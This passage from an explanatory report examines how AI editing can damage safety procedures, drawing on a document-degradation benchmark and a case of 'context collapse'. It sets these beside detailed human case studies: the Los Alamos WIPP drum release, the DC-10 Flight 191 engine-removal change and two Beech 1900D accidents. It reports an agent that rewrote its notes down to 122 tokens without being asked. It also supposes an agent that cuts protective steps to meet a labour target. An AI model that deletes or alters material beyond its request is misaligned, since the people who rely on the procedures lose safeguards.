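A simpler way to compare the two versions is to ask another model whether they mean the same thing. Laban and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT 5.4's ratings with the scores from their own programs. For pairs of documents of similar length, the rank correlation was 0.47, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order. Models used as judges tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that looked much like the original. The test used a single general rating for each whole document,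 and a model that checks one value at a time might do considerably better.

### How much of this applies to work procedures

In May 2026, the same three researchers responded to the most dramatic headlines about the paper with Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long jobs with little human checking, and say that it doesn't measure a model's overall ability or whether users get what they want. They also call their tool setup simplified, and argue that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34%, and at less than 1% for Python.

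Most of this is fair. A nuclear plant that follows its own rules would never let a model make 20 edits in a row without review, so the 25% figure doesn't predict how much of a plant's procedures AI will damage. The edits were also much larger than most procedure changes. Splitting a ledger into a dozen files and putting it back together gives a model far more opportunities for error than correcting a valve number does. Because the score covers a pair of edits, some of the damage comes from reverse edits that nobody would request in ordinary work.

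The claim about commercial products is less well supported, because Microsoft Research gives no measurements of how much verification and better tools reduce the loss. They very likely help, but how much depends on whether the checks catch the errors the model makes. For example, a check designed to find missing text will not catch a wrong number.

The age of the models is a better reason for caution. The newest one in the test came out in March 2026. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if this pace continued. The models available in December 2026 probably do much better than those in the table, so a plant that is considering one should test it on its own procedures instead of relying on the old scores. Adapting the test for this requires a set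 of reversible edits, a program that breaks a procedure into its parts, and a way to compare the parts.

Laban and colleagues could not include requests to delete material or improve the style, because every edit in DELEGATE-52 has to be reversible. The supervisor's request to shorten the pump procedure is this kind of request, since no instruction can recover the hold from the shorter text once it is gone. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures how much a model loses when it is supposed to keep everything, and even a perfect score would not show that the model can judge what is safe to remove.

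### Context collapse

In a related experiment, a model shortened a text without being asked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, studied agents that keep notes on how to do their work, rather like a runbook. After each task, the agent adds what it has learned to its notes, and it reads them before the next task. In the method that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model rewrote all of the notes at every step.

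Zhang and colleagues tested a note-keeping agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. The researchers call this "context collapse".

This is a single case with one method, so it can't show how often such a collapse happens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk applies whenever a model rewrites a long text from beginning to end, which fits the results for long documents in DELEGATE-52. The case is also an extreme example of deletion. Any reviewer would notice that 99% of a document had disappeared, and a program that compares the lengths would stop the edit without a reviewer, but the agent had no such check.

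A less dramatic problem, "brevity bias", may be harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues describe how software that repeatedly improves a set of instructions ends up with something short and general. They cite earlier work on instructions for testing software, where repeated revision kept producing variations on "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That sentence is correct but gives a programmer almost no help. A work procedure that became equally general would have steps like "Drain the tank slowly".

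The paper's remedy is to store the notes as separate numbered items. The model proposes additions or changes to particular items, and an ordinary program inserts them, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the rest. With this and other changes, agents scored 10.6% higher on average than with Zhang and colleagues' comparison methods. Procedures already consist of numbered steps, so this approach should suit them well.

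The way the system removes duplicates would need changing first. To stop the notes from growing forever, it looks for items with similar meanings and deletes the repeats. But a procedure often repeats a step on purpose, for instance when a worker has to check the same valve before and after a test, and steps for two different pumps may differ by a single character. The system could delete one of these steps while leaving every remaining line exactly as its writer approved it.

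## Los Alamos, 2012–2014: one changed word in a waste-packing procedure

Nobody had to work from the documents that the models damaged in DELEGATE-52, but a similar error in a real procedure caused a radioactive release in New Mexico. People made that error without any AI involvement. In August 2012, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, revised the procedure for repacking some of its old waste. Specialists had recommended mixing the waste with clay, but the new version called for an "organic" absorbent, and workers used cat litter made from wheat. In February 2014, one of the drums burst in an underground repository and contaminated 21 people. The repository stayed closed for nearly three years.

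### Why the waste needed clay

Between 1979 and 1991, plutonium work at Los Alamos produced nitrate salt waste, which staff dried, sealed in drums and stored. The laboratory later had to repack it for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico, that does not accept loose liquids. *OE-WIPP Event Presentation* (Erickson, 2015), by a manager at the laboratory, describes how workers did this. They opened each drum in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, and drained off any liquid. They neutralised the liquid if necessary and soaked it up with absorbent, then mixed more absorbent into the salts and packed the mixture into new drums.

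Nitrates are oxidisers, meaning they supply oxygen to a reaction, so a fuel mixed with them can burn without air. The absorbent therefore had to make the salts less reactive as well as soak up liquid. A testing centre at New Mexico Tech had measured how much inert material would stop the most reactive mixture of nitrate salts from counting as an oxidiser. The Difficult Waste Team at Los Alamos used those results to work out that every litre of salt needed at least 1.2 litres of zeolite or kitty litter. Zeolite and ordinary kitty litter are minerals and do not burn.

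The team put this in a white paper in May 2012. Workers had previously added an organic (carbon-based) polymer, and organic materials can act as fuel. An official from the team later told investigators that, for this reason, the laboratory and two federal offices had received notice in 2012 to stop using the polymer with nitrates. The revision was therefore meant to remove organic material from the drums.

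### The revised step

Los Alamos decided in July 2012 to adopt the white paper's absorbent, and the revised procedure took effect on 1 August. World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015) quotes the new step: "ensure an organic absorbent (kitty litter/Zeolite absorbent) is added". The U.S. Department of Energy's Accident Investigation Board, appointed to find the cause of the release, concluded that the step departed from the recommendation by specifying "organic" and leaving out "clay".

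The step contradicted itself, since zeolite is not organic. But wheat litter is organic kitty litter, so a worker could reasonably think it met the requirement.

The step also required at least 1.5 parts absorbent to 1 part waste, which was stricter than the white paper, and Erickson reports that workers mixed in three parts of litter. Extra clay would have added a margin of safety, but wheat is a fuel, so the step in effect required a minimum amount of fuel. A reviewer who compared only the ratio with the white paper would have been reassured.

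Erickson, World Nuclear News and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) give the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1985 | Staff pack the original drum of nitrate salts |
| May 2012 | The Difficult Waste Team recommends kitty litter or zeolite clay |
| 1 August 2012 | The revised procedure takes effect |
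| October 2012 | Workers begin using wheat litter on salts previously treated with the polymer |
| March 2013 | A further revision tells workers to neutralise liquids but names no neutraliser |
| September 2013 | Workers begin using a liquid neutraliser that can react with oxidisers |
| 4 December 2013 | Workers repack the original drum as drum 68660 and one other |
| 31 January 2014 | WIPP staff place drum 68660 underground |
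| 14 February 2014 | Drum 68660 bursts |

### What happened inside drum 68660

The carbohydrates in the wheat reacted with the nitrate salts and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction until the drum's vent and seal could no longer contain the gas. *Cookoff Modeling of a WIPP waste drum (68660)* describes a computer model of the drum. With zeolite in place of the wheat litter, the overall reaction would have absorbed heat instead of releasing it. This is good evidence that the drum would not have burst if workers had used the recommended material, though the model depends on an estimate of the drum's contents.

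The litter was only part of the cause. Los Alamos calculated that litter and sodium nitrate alone would react at about 300 °C. The unusual mixture of acids, salts, metals and organic material in drum 68660 could react at about 60 °C, but something had to warm it to that temperature. One of Erickson's slides reads, "We can explain energetic reactions, but not initiation."

The department also set up a Technical Assessment Team to study the chemistry. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team* notes that the team's leaders came from several national laboratories and that Los Alamos was not listed as a member. In March 2015, the team concluded that a single drum was the source of the release and that its incompatible contents had reacted, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2015). But the Associated Press reported that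 the team could not determine the cause of the breach with absolute certainty.

The WIPP Site Incident Independent Review Team, which examined this work later in 2015, gave the main reasons: nobody knew exactly what was in the drum, no two drums were alike, and investigators had too little access to the burst drum to analyse its contents physically. The Board also found that the laboratory's paperwork did not contain enough information to describe the contents of its drums accurately.

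### The cost and the other drums

The 21 people had low levels of contamination inside their bodies and none on the outside, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015). Monitoring also found traces of plutonium and americium beyond the site. In April 2015, the restart was expected in 2016, but the plant did not resume disposing of waste until January 2017.

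Published costs cover different things. The Inspector General reported in September 2014 that WIPP had spent $19.9 million and that Los Alamos had spent $1.1 million by June. Gizmodo's *How a Typo May Have Turned a Drum of Radioactive Waste* gives $500 million for the plan to recover the repository. That figure is the best available indication of the scale, but it is an estimate made before most of the work was done.

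Counts of the other drums vary because the sources include different kinds of waste. The most useful figure is from Exchange Monitor's *‘Unique Combination’ Of Materials in Breached WIPP Drum Found in Second Container*, which reports that 678 repacked drums held nitrate salts, organic absorbent and metal impurities. The Inspector General counted 713 drums, including nitrate salts that workers had not repacked. Gizmodo's much higher figure of up to 5,565 covers other kinds of waste packed with organic litter. Gizmodo reports that only 16 of those drums were highly acidic and contained nitrate salts, like the one that burst.

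Los Alamos took four years to plan and carry out the treatment of nearly 90 containers still on its site, according to Weapons Complex Monitor, and others remained in storage in Texas.

Workers followed the new step for more than a year with no sign of trouble, because hundreds of drums with the wrong absorbent did not burst. Anyone who asked whether the step worked in practice would have been told that it did. Validation would not have found the error either, because wheat litter absorbs liquid well.

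### Where the word came from

In the best-known account, the cause was a typing error. Gizmodo, summarising the Santa Fe New Mexican, quotes a May 2014 e-mail exchange between two people who worked on WIPP. One asked whether it seemed strange that the procedure specifically required organic litter. The other replied that the general consensus was "a typo that wasn't caught". The man who replied was on the team that decides whether WIPP can accept waste, so he was passing on an opinion about another organisation's document. Earlier e-mails had suggested that somebody chose organic litter on purpose because clay litter was dusty or perfumed.

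The Inspector General's staff searched the documents for the word "organic." It did not appear in the May white paper or in the July decision to revise the procedure. The August revision was the first of these documents to call for organic litter. The procedure writer told the staff that nobody had provided the white paper or the decision document. The revision relied instead on handwritten notes, which already called for an organic absorbent.

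The interviews did not establish who first used the word. An official at Energy Solutions, the subcontractor that helped repack the waste, said the Difficult Waste Team had approved organic litter verbally at a meeting. The team's official denied using the word and did not believe anyone else had.

The Board's conclusion was narrower than the press account. It established that the step did not match the recommendation and blamed the way the laboratory developed and reviewed procedures. It did not list a typing error among the causes. The Inspector General wrote that someone had "reportedly" added the word inadvertently, but the handwritten notes make a typing error unlikely. Somebody may have misheard "an inorganic absorbent" as "an organic absorbent", or may have meant what they wrote.

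This affects which check could have caught the mistake. A proofreader who compared the typed step with the notes would have found a typing error, but would have approved a step that matched the notes. Finding an error in the notes would have required checking against the white paper.

Earlier versions of the procedure had never named the polymer, so someone comparing them with the new version would have seen a new instruction about absorbent but no indication that it was meant to end the use of an organic one. When the Inspector General asked why workers had stopped using the polymer, the laboratory could produce only a March 2012 e-mail that put the processing of salt waste on hold.

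### Why the checks failed

The Department of Energy's *Phase II Accident Investigation Board Briefing* (2015) lists 24 conclusions and 40 "judgments of need", or problems that someone had to correct. Los Alamos is a government laboratory and did not follow the change-control rules for commercial reactors, but the change went through all of the laboratory's several layers of review.

Specialّists had the first chance to catch the error. According to the Inspector General, industrial hygiene, quality assurance, engineering and radiation protection staff reviewed documents for the revision. The laboratory did not require anyone to review the chemistry. An official explained that the signature page often came pre-filled with a standard list of departments, which did not necessarily match what a particular change needed. A full page of signatures may also have led each reviewer to assume that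 someone else had checked the absorbent.

The laboratory also had a job hazard analysis, which identifies the dangers of a task and the controls for them. The Board found that reviewers compared the proposed change with this analysis but failed to recognise the danger of mixing organic absorbent with nitrates, although the information was easy to find. In 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency had published a case study describing the mixing of oxidisers with organic solvents as inherently hazardous. Erickson acknowledged that Los Alamos had not considered how the particular combinations of materials in the drums might react.

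The same weakness allowed a second hazard in 2013. Because the new neutralising step did not name a product, its reviewers had no specific chemical to assess. Workers later began using a product with an ingredient that reacts strongly with oxidisers. Its safety data sheet listed no incompatible materials but included an instruction to read the sheets for the chemicals used with it. Officials admitted that nobody had done the required review of the ingredients. Drum 68660 contained acid neutralised with triethanolamine, an organic compound.

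Permit review failed for a different reason. One office checked the revision against the laboratory's environmental permits, but early in 2012 Los Alamos had wrongly concluded that the nitrate salts did not meet the federal criteria for ignitable or reactive waste. A reviewer who trusted that classification would have underestimated the hazard. The laboratory also treated corrosive liquids in ways that the permit did not allow, and reported this only in July 2014. A correct permit review might have stopped the work even if nobody had noticed the word "organic". The Board identified the "local root cause" of the accident as the contractor's failure to understand and apply both the permit and the controls that the department's Carlsbad office had directed.

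The next safeguard was contractor assurance, the system that Los Alamos National Security, the company running the laboratory, used to find its own weaknesses. The Board found that this system had missed problems in how staff changed procedures, analysed hazards, repacked the waste and used feedback. An audit of this kind would probably not have caught one wrong word, but it could have revealed that staff were making chemical changes to procedures without involving a chemist. Feedback from the people doing the work was not a strong safeguard either. The Energy Solutions official told the Inspector General that the company was responsible for carrying out the laboratory's procedures, not for developing them.

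The Board found that the audits certifying waste for WIPP left out key parts of packaging and that federal offices had unclear responsibilities. The "systemic root cause" it identified was that two of these offices, the Los Alamos Field Office and the National Transuranic Program, had not made sure that the laboratory's repacking procedures were adequate.

After Los Alamos released the revised procedure, the Central Characterization Project, which certified the waste for WIPP, had the best opportunity to catch the error. It received the procedure in September 2012 and raised no concerns. Los Alamos had to notify the project of such changes, but the project did not have to reply. For more than a year, the project's own records, which described the waste for disposal, contradicted the procedure by wrongly listing the absorbent as "kitty litter (clay)".

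Los Alamos had also agreed with the state to ship 3,706 cubic metres of waste by 30 June 2014, and had removed 90% of it before the work stopped. The deadline may have discouraged people from asking awkward questions, but the Board's briefing does not list it as a cause.

Two of the Inspector General's recommendations seem especially useful because they would have helped every reviewer. The laboratory should give the specialists' documents to the procedure writer and tell writers and reviewers why a change is being made. If the change form had said "to keep organic material away from nitrates", even a reviewer who knew no chemistry could have seen that the step required the opposite.

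### What carries over to an AI edit

A language model could easily make this kind of substitution. "Inorganic" and "organic" differ only by a prefix, like the Spanish words that a model confused in the simplification study. A word-by-word comparison with the white paper would reveal the change, but counting steps would not.

An AI agent could also be in the procedure writer's position. If a supervisor gave it a transcript of the meeting that contained "organic" and asked it to update the procedure, a careful agent would copy the word. Microsoft's rule of exact copying would preserve the error, because it is already in the source. An agent asked to improve the wording could notice the contradiction and delete "Zeolite", which was the only clue on the page that the instruction was wrong.

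The number of times a procedure is repeated matters whether a person or an AI agent edits it. One sentence affected hundreds of drums, and only an unusual combination of contents in one of them exposed the problem. By then, most of the other drums were underground, and correcting the procedure could not change their contents.

The case doesn't show how often an AI agent would make such a mistake, or whether it would do so more often than a person. An agent may well have done better here. The danger of mixing nitrates with organic material is well documented, and an agent could have compared the draft with the white paper in seconds, but only if it had access to the white paper, which the human writer did not.

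Investigators at Los Alamos had handwritten notes and two conflicting memories of a meeting. With an AI agent, they could check its log, if the organisation kept it, to see which files the agent opened and what instructions it received. Such a log would have shown straight away that the writer never saw the white paper, but not who first said "organic".

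## American Airlines Flight 191: an airline changes an engine-removal procedure

Engineers at American Airlines changed the engine-removal procedure deliberately and for sensible reasons. At Los Alamos, by contrast, investigators never established who had changed the meaning of the waste procedure, or whether they meant to.

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of American Airlines Flight 191, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, tore off during take-off from Chicago O'Hare airport, along with the pylon that held it to the wing. The aircraft crashed 31 seconds after lift-off, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the separation to a crack that mechanics had unknowingly made eight weeks earlier. They had been removing the engine and pylon by a new method that saved about 200 hours of labour per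 aircraft.

### Two ways to remove an engine

The pylon hangs from the wing on spherical bearings set in a forward and an aft bulkhead. Some of these bearings had caused problems in service, and McDonnell Douglas issued bulletins in 1975 and 1978 on how to replace them. Replacing them required taking the pylon off the wing. The engine itself needed no work, but under the maintenance manual's procedure, mechanics were to remove it first and then the pylon. In the 1975 bulletin, McDonnell Douglas recommended replacing the bearings when the engine was being removed anyway.

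American could not predict when an engine would need changing, so it scheduled the work for major maintenance visits, when the engines would otherwise have stayed on. Its engineers decided to have mechanics lower the engine and pylon together on a forklift. This saved labour and left 27 hydraulic lines, fuel lines, cables and wires to disconnect instead of 79. The NTSB describes the second benefit as more important for safety, presumably because mechanics can make a mistake reconnecting any of them.

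The passages that the NTSB quotes from the 1975 bulletin give no reason for removing the engine first. The investigators inferred that McDonnell Douglas knew how precise the work had to be.

### How the forklift cracked the pylon

A bolt joins the aft bulkhead to a clevis, a forked fitting under the wing. A flange runs along the top of the bulkhead, and the design left only 0.08 inches (2 mm) between the clevis and the bolt heads on this flange. Once mechanics remove the joining bolt, the flange can move up and hit the clevis.

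If the forward attachments are still in place, they act as a pivot, with the engine well in front and the flange behind. When the forks sink, the engine drops and the flange rises. The force on the flange depends on the weight in front of the pivot and its distance from the pivot.

| | Pylon alone | Engine and pylon together |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,865 lb | 13,477 lb |
| Distance from forward attachments to centre of gravity | about 3 ft | about 9 ft |
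| Greatest load on the aft bulkhead | about 900 lb | over 20,000 lb |

The last row follows from the first two. The aft bulkhead is about 6 ft from the pivot, so if the forklift stops carrying the load, the bulkhead has to resist 13,477 × 9 ÷ 6, or about 20,200 lb. In tests after the crash, the flange cracked at less than 8,000 lb. With the engine already off, the same mistake would probably do no harm, although the NTSB did not rule out damage.

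The forklift was poorly suited to such a small gap. McDonnell Douglas tested the same model and found that an experienced operator could move the load in steps of about 0.19 to 0.25 inches. Tests also showed that the forks could sink an inch in 30 minutes without power, and testimony indicated that the forklift at American had run out of fuel during the job. A drop of 0.4 inches at the centre of gravity, which would take 12 minutes at that rate, was enough to make a 7-inch crack.

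The crack on the accident aircraft was 10 inches long before metal fatigue extended it to about 13. The longest crack on any other aircraft was 6 inches. Only the accident aircraft had shims, thin metal spacers, on top of the flange, but tests did not show whether they made the crack longer. The flange may also have hit the clevis more than once.

### The mechanics change the order

American's written procedure, an engineering change order issued in July 1978, kept the manual's sequence. Mechanics were to remove the forward attachments, then a link that carries the engine's thrust, and finally the aft bolt. Instead, they removed the aft bolt first.

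American's mechanics began removing the aft bolt first in 1977, when the airline replaced the bearings on four DC-10s for a foreign airline. The forward attachments on the first aircraft were hard to remove, and the mechanics found that they came off more easily if the aft bolt was already out. The change order American wrote for its own fleet included no warning that the sequence mattered, so maintenance staff treated it as a checklist for signing off completed steps. Nobody formally told the engineers who wrote the order about the difficulty. Engineers had watched only the lowering and raising on the first two foreign aircraft, so they did not see the mechanics struggle with the attachments.

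Removing the aft bolt first turned the forward attachments into a pivot, and the NTSB concluded that this order greatly increased the risk. But the written order was also risky. If the forklift was slightly out of position, the aft bolt would still be under load when the mechanics reached it, and the pylon could jump as they forced the bolt out. The mechanics removed the aft bolt first partly because the written procedure was very hard to carry out.

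On the accident aircraft, the night shift removed the aft bolt and went off duty on 30 March 1979. Two day-shift mechanics then saw the top of the bulkhead resting against bolts on the clevis, which could happen only if the flange had already bent. They found that the engine stand was misaligned, moved it about 12 inches and continued. After the engine was back on the wing, the work cards required an inspector to check the connections and look for leaks, but not to check the bulkhead.

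After the crash, inspectors found no damage on the four foreign aircraft. These were DC-10-30s, which have more clearance above the flange than the DC-10-10s in American's own fleet. American had in effect validated its method on a version of the aircraft that the method was less likely to damage.

### Who assessed the change

Under the rules of 1979, an airline could write its own step-by-step maintenance procedures without approval from the manufacturer or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. This left the assessment to American's engineers, who discussed the forklift informally. The engineer who wrote the procedure knew that the forklift could apply large forces, but believed that operators could control it to within "very small fractions" of an inch. The department did not formally analyse what would happen if an operator made a mistake or the forklift failed,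 and had never done such an analysis for a change order.

McDonnell Douglas knew about the plan by March 1977, because American had asked for the centre of gravity of the combined engine and pylon. The manufacturer supplied it about a week later. Its field representative told investigators he had warned American that the company "would not encourage this procedure" because of the risk in reattaching the assembly. A production manager at American remembered only a concern about clearances, and had assumed it meant a different gap, in front of and behind the bearing. Whichever account is more accurate, the warning seems to have been oral, and American's written procedure did not mention the need for precision. Flight Safety Australia's *Shortcut to destruction* points out that McDonnell Douglas had no legal power to prohibit the method.

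The FAA knew even less, because its local office had asked American to send only the cover sheets of change orders, without the technical details. The cover sheet for this one classified the work as minor and listed the two bulletins, which the FAA had approved. The inspector saw no reason to look further, but the approval covered the design of the new bearings, not how an airline installed them. He learned on 30 May, five days after the crash, that American was removing the engine and pylon together. Like the note "No change of intent" in the pump example, the word "minor" came from the organisation making the change and discouraged anyone else from reading the details.

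### The damage at Continental Airlines

Before the crash, Continental cracked two flanges while using a similar forklift method. On 19 December 1978, its mechanics removed the forward attachments and replaced the aft bolt with a temporary pin. When they took out the pin, the rear of the pylon moved up and they heard a noise like a pistol shot. On 22 February 1979, a lead mechanic asked the forklift operator to raise the front of the engine, but the operator lowered it. In both cases the forward attachments were already off, so the damage did not depend on the reversed order that American's mechanics used.

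Continental attributed both cracks to maintenance error, repaired them and returned the aircraft to service. A manufacturer did not have to report a defect to the FAA if it decided that improper maintenance had caused it. The FAA and the airlines also read the rule on reporting cracks as covering only problems that arose in service, so they did not count damage done in a hangar. Airlines had to write a report on any "major" repair, but could simply keep it on file for an inspector. The meaning of "major" was also unclear, and Continental's FAA inspector said people had argued about it for 30 years.

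McDonnell Douglas sent every DC-10 operator a warning of sorts in a company bulletin dated 5 January 1979. An engineer who had helped with the first repair wrote a short paragraph explaining that the pylon had shifted while mechanics were lowering it and that its rear end had hit the clevis. The paragraph did not mention the forklift or that the engine was still attached. The same issue covered a lightning strike, a faulty air conditioning unit and a flight attendant's injury in a galley lift. American was on the distribution list, but the staff responsible for the pylon work did not know about the paragraph. Continental found its copy in a library after the crash.

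The second crack, in almost the same place, should have raised doubts about the method. The NTSB criticised both companies for continuing to blame individual mistakes.

### What inspectors found after the crash

Inspectors found cracked flanges on six more DC-10s in service, four at American and two at Continental. That brought the total to nine aircraft, including the one that crashed and two that Continental had repaired earlier.

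US airlines had removed and reinstalled 175 pylon and engine assemblies. In 88 cases they had kept the engine and pylon together, using a forklift for 76 and an overhead crane for 12. All nine cracks came from the forklift jobs, a rate of about one in eight. There were no cracks in the 87 jobs where the engine was removed first, which is strong evidence that this method was safer. The 12 crane jobs are much weaker evidence that a crane was safer than a forklift, because even at the forklift's rate there would be about a 22% chance of no cracks in 12 jobs.

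These figures show that most forklift jobs did no damage. The cracks were also in a place that was hard to see, so the method seemed to work. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979), sent to the FAA ten days after the crash, asked for an immediate end to lowering the pylon with the engine attached. Investigators were worried that airlines would damage more aircraft while correcting the faults found in the first inspections.

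The accident had other causes besides the changed procedure. As the pylon broke away, it cut hydraulic lines in the wing, and some of the slats, panels that provide extra lift at low speed, retracted. This raised the left wing's stalling speed from 124 to 159 knots. The aircraft also lost its stall warning. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* notes that the pilots thought they had an ordinary engine failure. They had reached 172 knots, but American's emergency procedure called for climbing at a lower speed, which was 153 knots that day. They slowed down as instructed, and at 159 knots the aircraft began to roll. In simulator tests, pilots could keep control at higher speeds. The emergency procedure was reasonable for a failed engine on an intact wing, and the pilots could not have known that the wing was damaged.

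### Saving time at a cost nobody measured

American's engineers reduced both of the things they counted, labour and disconnections, but nobody calculated the load on the flange. The old sequence had kept that load low as a side effect, though to anyone reading the manual it would have seemed merely slow. Editing any procedure toward a target carries the same danger. Some time-consuming steps also provide protection, and if the text doesn't identify them, the easiest way to save time may be to remove that protection.

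The engineers could have known that the change was hazardous. They had the weight and the centre of gravity, the calculation below the table is simple, and the manufacturer had given them some kind of warning. But no rule required anyone to do the calculation before the change took effect. The NTSB recommended that airlines be required to analyse the hazards of any procedure that departed from the manufacturer's manual and involved work near important structural parts, and then submit the procedure to the FAA for approval. This seems a better test than whether a change is major or minor, because it depends on what the work could damage.

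Writing down the reason for a step also helps only if the reason is correct. In November 2025, an engine came off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft at Louisville, and the crash killed 15 people. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of a bearing in the engine mount years earlier. UPS told investigators that it had not required them because Boeing had wrongly said that a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. An editor looking for inspections to cut could have relied on that statement and removed one that was needed.

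### An AI agent with the same goal

This evidence, too, comes only from people. But an AI agent given the manual, the bulletins and an instruction to reduce labour would find a labour-intensive sequence with no stated reason, and removing the engine and pylon together would improve every figure it had been asked to improve. A current agent could easily calculate the load on the flange if somebody asked what the new method might damage. It is less certain to do so when asked only to save time, so the request should also state what must not get worse.

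An agent could have made better use of the January 1979 bulletin than American did. The relevant paragraph appeared after American had issued its change order, but 12 weeks before mechanics worked on the accident aircraft. An agent that compared every new incident report with the procedures already in use might have linked it to American's procedure, even though the paragraph did not mention a forklift. The airline would have had to use the agent to monitor approved procedures as well as to shorten them.

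The mechanics' shortcut would be harder for an agent to handle. If it read only the change order, it would be editing a sequence that people had stopped following. If it learned from finished jobs, like the agent at Amazon Web Services, it might treat the mechanics' departure from the written sequence as a gap in the document. The crews had completed the work and signed every step, so the obvious suggestion would be to put the aft bolt first. Before accepting that edit, a reviewer would need to ask the mechanics why they had changed the sequence, and would then learn how hard the forklift was to position.

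## Two Beech 1900D accidents: a wrong drawing and skipped steps

Two accidents in 2003 involved the Beech 1900D, a 19-seat turboprop built by Raytheon Aircraft. The maintenance errors behind them were much easier to find than the cracks in the DC-10 pylons, which were hard to see even for someone looking at the right part. In each case, two people could have found the error before the flight if one had moved a control in the cockpit while the other watched the tail.

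Both errors affected the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Each elevator has a smaller hinged surface, called a trim tab, so the pilot doesn't have to push or pull constantly on the controls. Pilots adjust the tabs with a wheel in the cockpit or electric switches.

### Colgan Air: a drum drawn backwards

On 26 August 2003, Colgan Air Flight 9446 took off from Hyannis, Massachusetts, without passengers and crashed into the sea within three minutes. Both pilots died. It was the aircraft's first flight since mechanics had replaced the cable that connects the trim wheel to the tail.

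The cable wraps around a drum in the cockpit, and its two ends run back through the aircraft. One end trims the nose up and the other trims it down. The NTSB's *Factual Report* found that the manual showed the drum backwards, so the nose-up end seemed to leave the back of the drum instead of the front. The written instructions were correct, according to AIN (2008). The drum's shape prevented anyone from installing it backwards, but mechanics could still route the cable around it the wrong way.

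The drawing may not have caused the mistake. The two mechanics said they had used the manual and that the drawing had not confused them. To reverse the trim, they also had to ignore an arrow on the drawing that showed which way was forward. They then had to cross the two ends of the cable somewhere along its length, because each end had a screw thread that fitted only one connector. The manual called for a lead wire, presumably to pull the new cable along the old one's path, but the mechanics marked some of the pulleys instead. The day shift had already removed the drum and left no notes, so the mechanics may never have seen the old cable in place. In its final report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB blamed the improper cable replacement and an inadequate check afterwards, and listed the drawing as a factor.

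A mechanic and an inspector said they had run the trim several times, by hand and electrically, and found nothing wrong. The manual's chapter on replacing the cable had no test and did not refer to the chapter that had one, so they had to decide for themselves what to look for. Turning the wheel would have moved the tabs freely but in the wrong direction. The right direction is not obvious, because a tab moves down to bring the nose up. The electric motor is in the tail, beyond the crossed cable, so the switches moved the tabs correctly while the wheel turned the wrong way. A person who watched only the tail during the electric test would have seen nothing unusual.

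In October 2003, a demonstration at Raytheon's site in Wichita reproduced the fault, and a trim check revealed it. The inspector at Colgan had spent part of the check in the cockpit and part at the tail. Someone at the tail could notice the reversal only by knowing which way the trim wheel was turning.

The reversed trim also made the pilots' response dangerous. Just after take-off, the captain reported a trim problem and called repeatedly for the trim to be rolled back. Flight recorder data show that the trim then moved further nose-down, faster than the electric motor could drive it. Investigators found the wheel in a nose-up position and the trim mechanism in the tail near its nose-down limit. The pilots had apparently turned the wheel by hand in the correct direction, which pushed the nose down. They eventually needed about 250 pounds of force on the controls. Pilots who repeated the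 flight in a simulator lost control in five of six attempts and came down off the runway in the sixth.

The crew could still have noticed the problem during the checklist for the first flight of the day. It included a test of the electric trim, when they might have seen the wheel turn the wrong way. The cockpit recording has no sign that they completed the checklist.

### Air Midwest: nine steps left out

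On 8 January 2003, the nose of Air Midwest Flight 5481 rose uncontrollably after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina. The aircraft hit a hangar and all 21 people on board died. The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) found that badly adjusted elevator controls caused the loss of control and that a load too far back made it worse.

Two nights earlier, a mechanic in Huntington, West Virginia, had found that the elevator cables were too loose. He had never done this work on a Beech 1900D and was learning it from the inspector on duty. The airline's task card referred him to a chapter of Raytheon's manual, which had a 25-step procedure for adjusting the whole elevator system but no separate one for cable tension alone. Raytheon and Air Midwest expected mechanics to complete the whole procedure whenever the tension was wrong, but neither the card nor the manual made this clear.

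Three of the steps did not apply to this aircraft. The mechanic skipped nine that did, with the inspector's agreement.

| Skipped step | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Remove cockpit seats and floorboards | A small access panel gave enough room |
| Set the length of a control rod | Needed only when replacing a cable |
| Set the stops for 20° of upward and 14° of downward travel | Adjusting tension did not require measuring travel |
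| Check the other stops (three steps) | Needed only when replacing a cable |
| Release the cable tension first | He could tighten the cables without doing this |
| Inspect the control column's support rollers | Needed only when replacing a cable |
| Calibrate the flight recorder's control sensor | The mechanic thought it unnecessary, and the inspector thought the aircraft had no recorder |

The inspector did not believe that Raytheon intended anyone to do the whole procedure for a tension adjustment, and said people had not done so in the past. Both men's reasons were plausible, but neither had the authority to skip a step. Air Midwest's manual required FAA approval for any departure from a procedure, and the night shift had no way to get it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA about both accidents, also pointed out that a procedure with several irrelevant steps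 encourages mechanics to skip relevant ones.

After the work, the elevators could move down only about 7°, half the required travel. Investigators could not establish exactly how this happened, but they got a similar result in one test by leaving a locking pin in place at the back of the system and putting another in the wrong position at the front.

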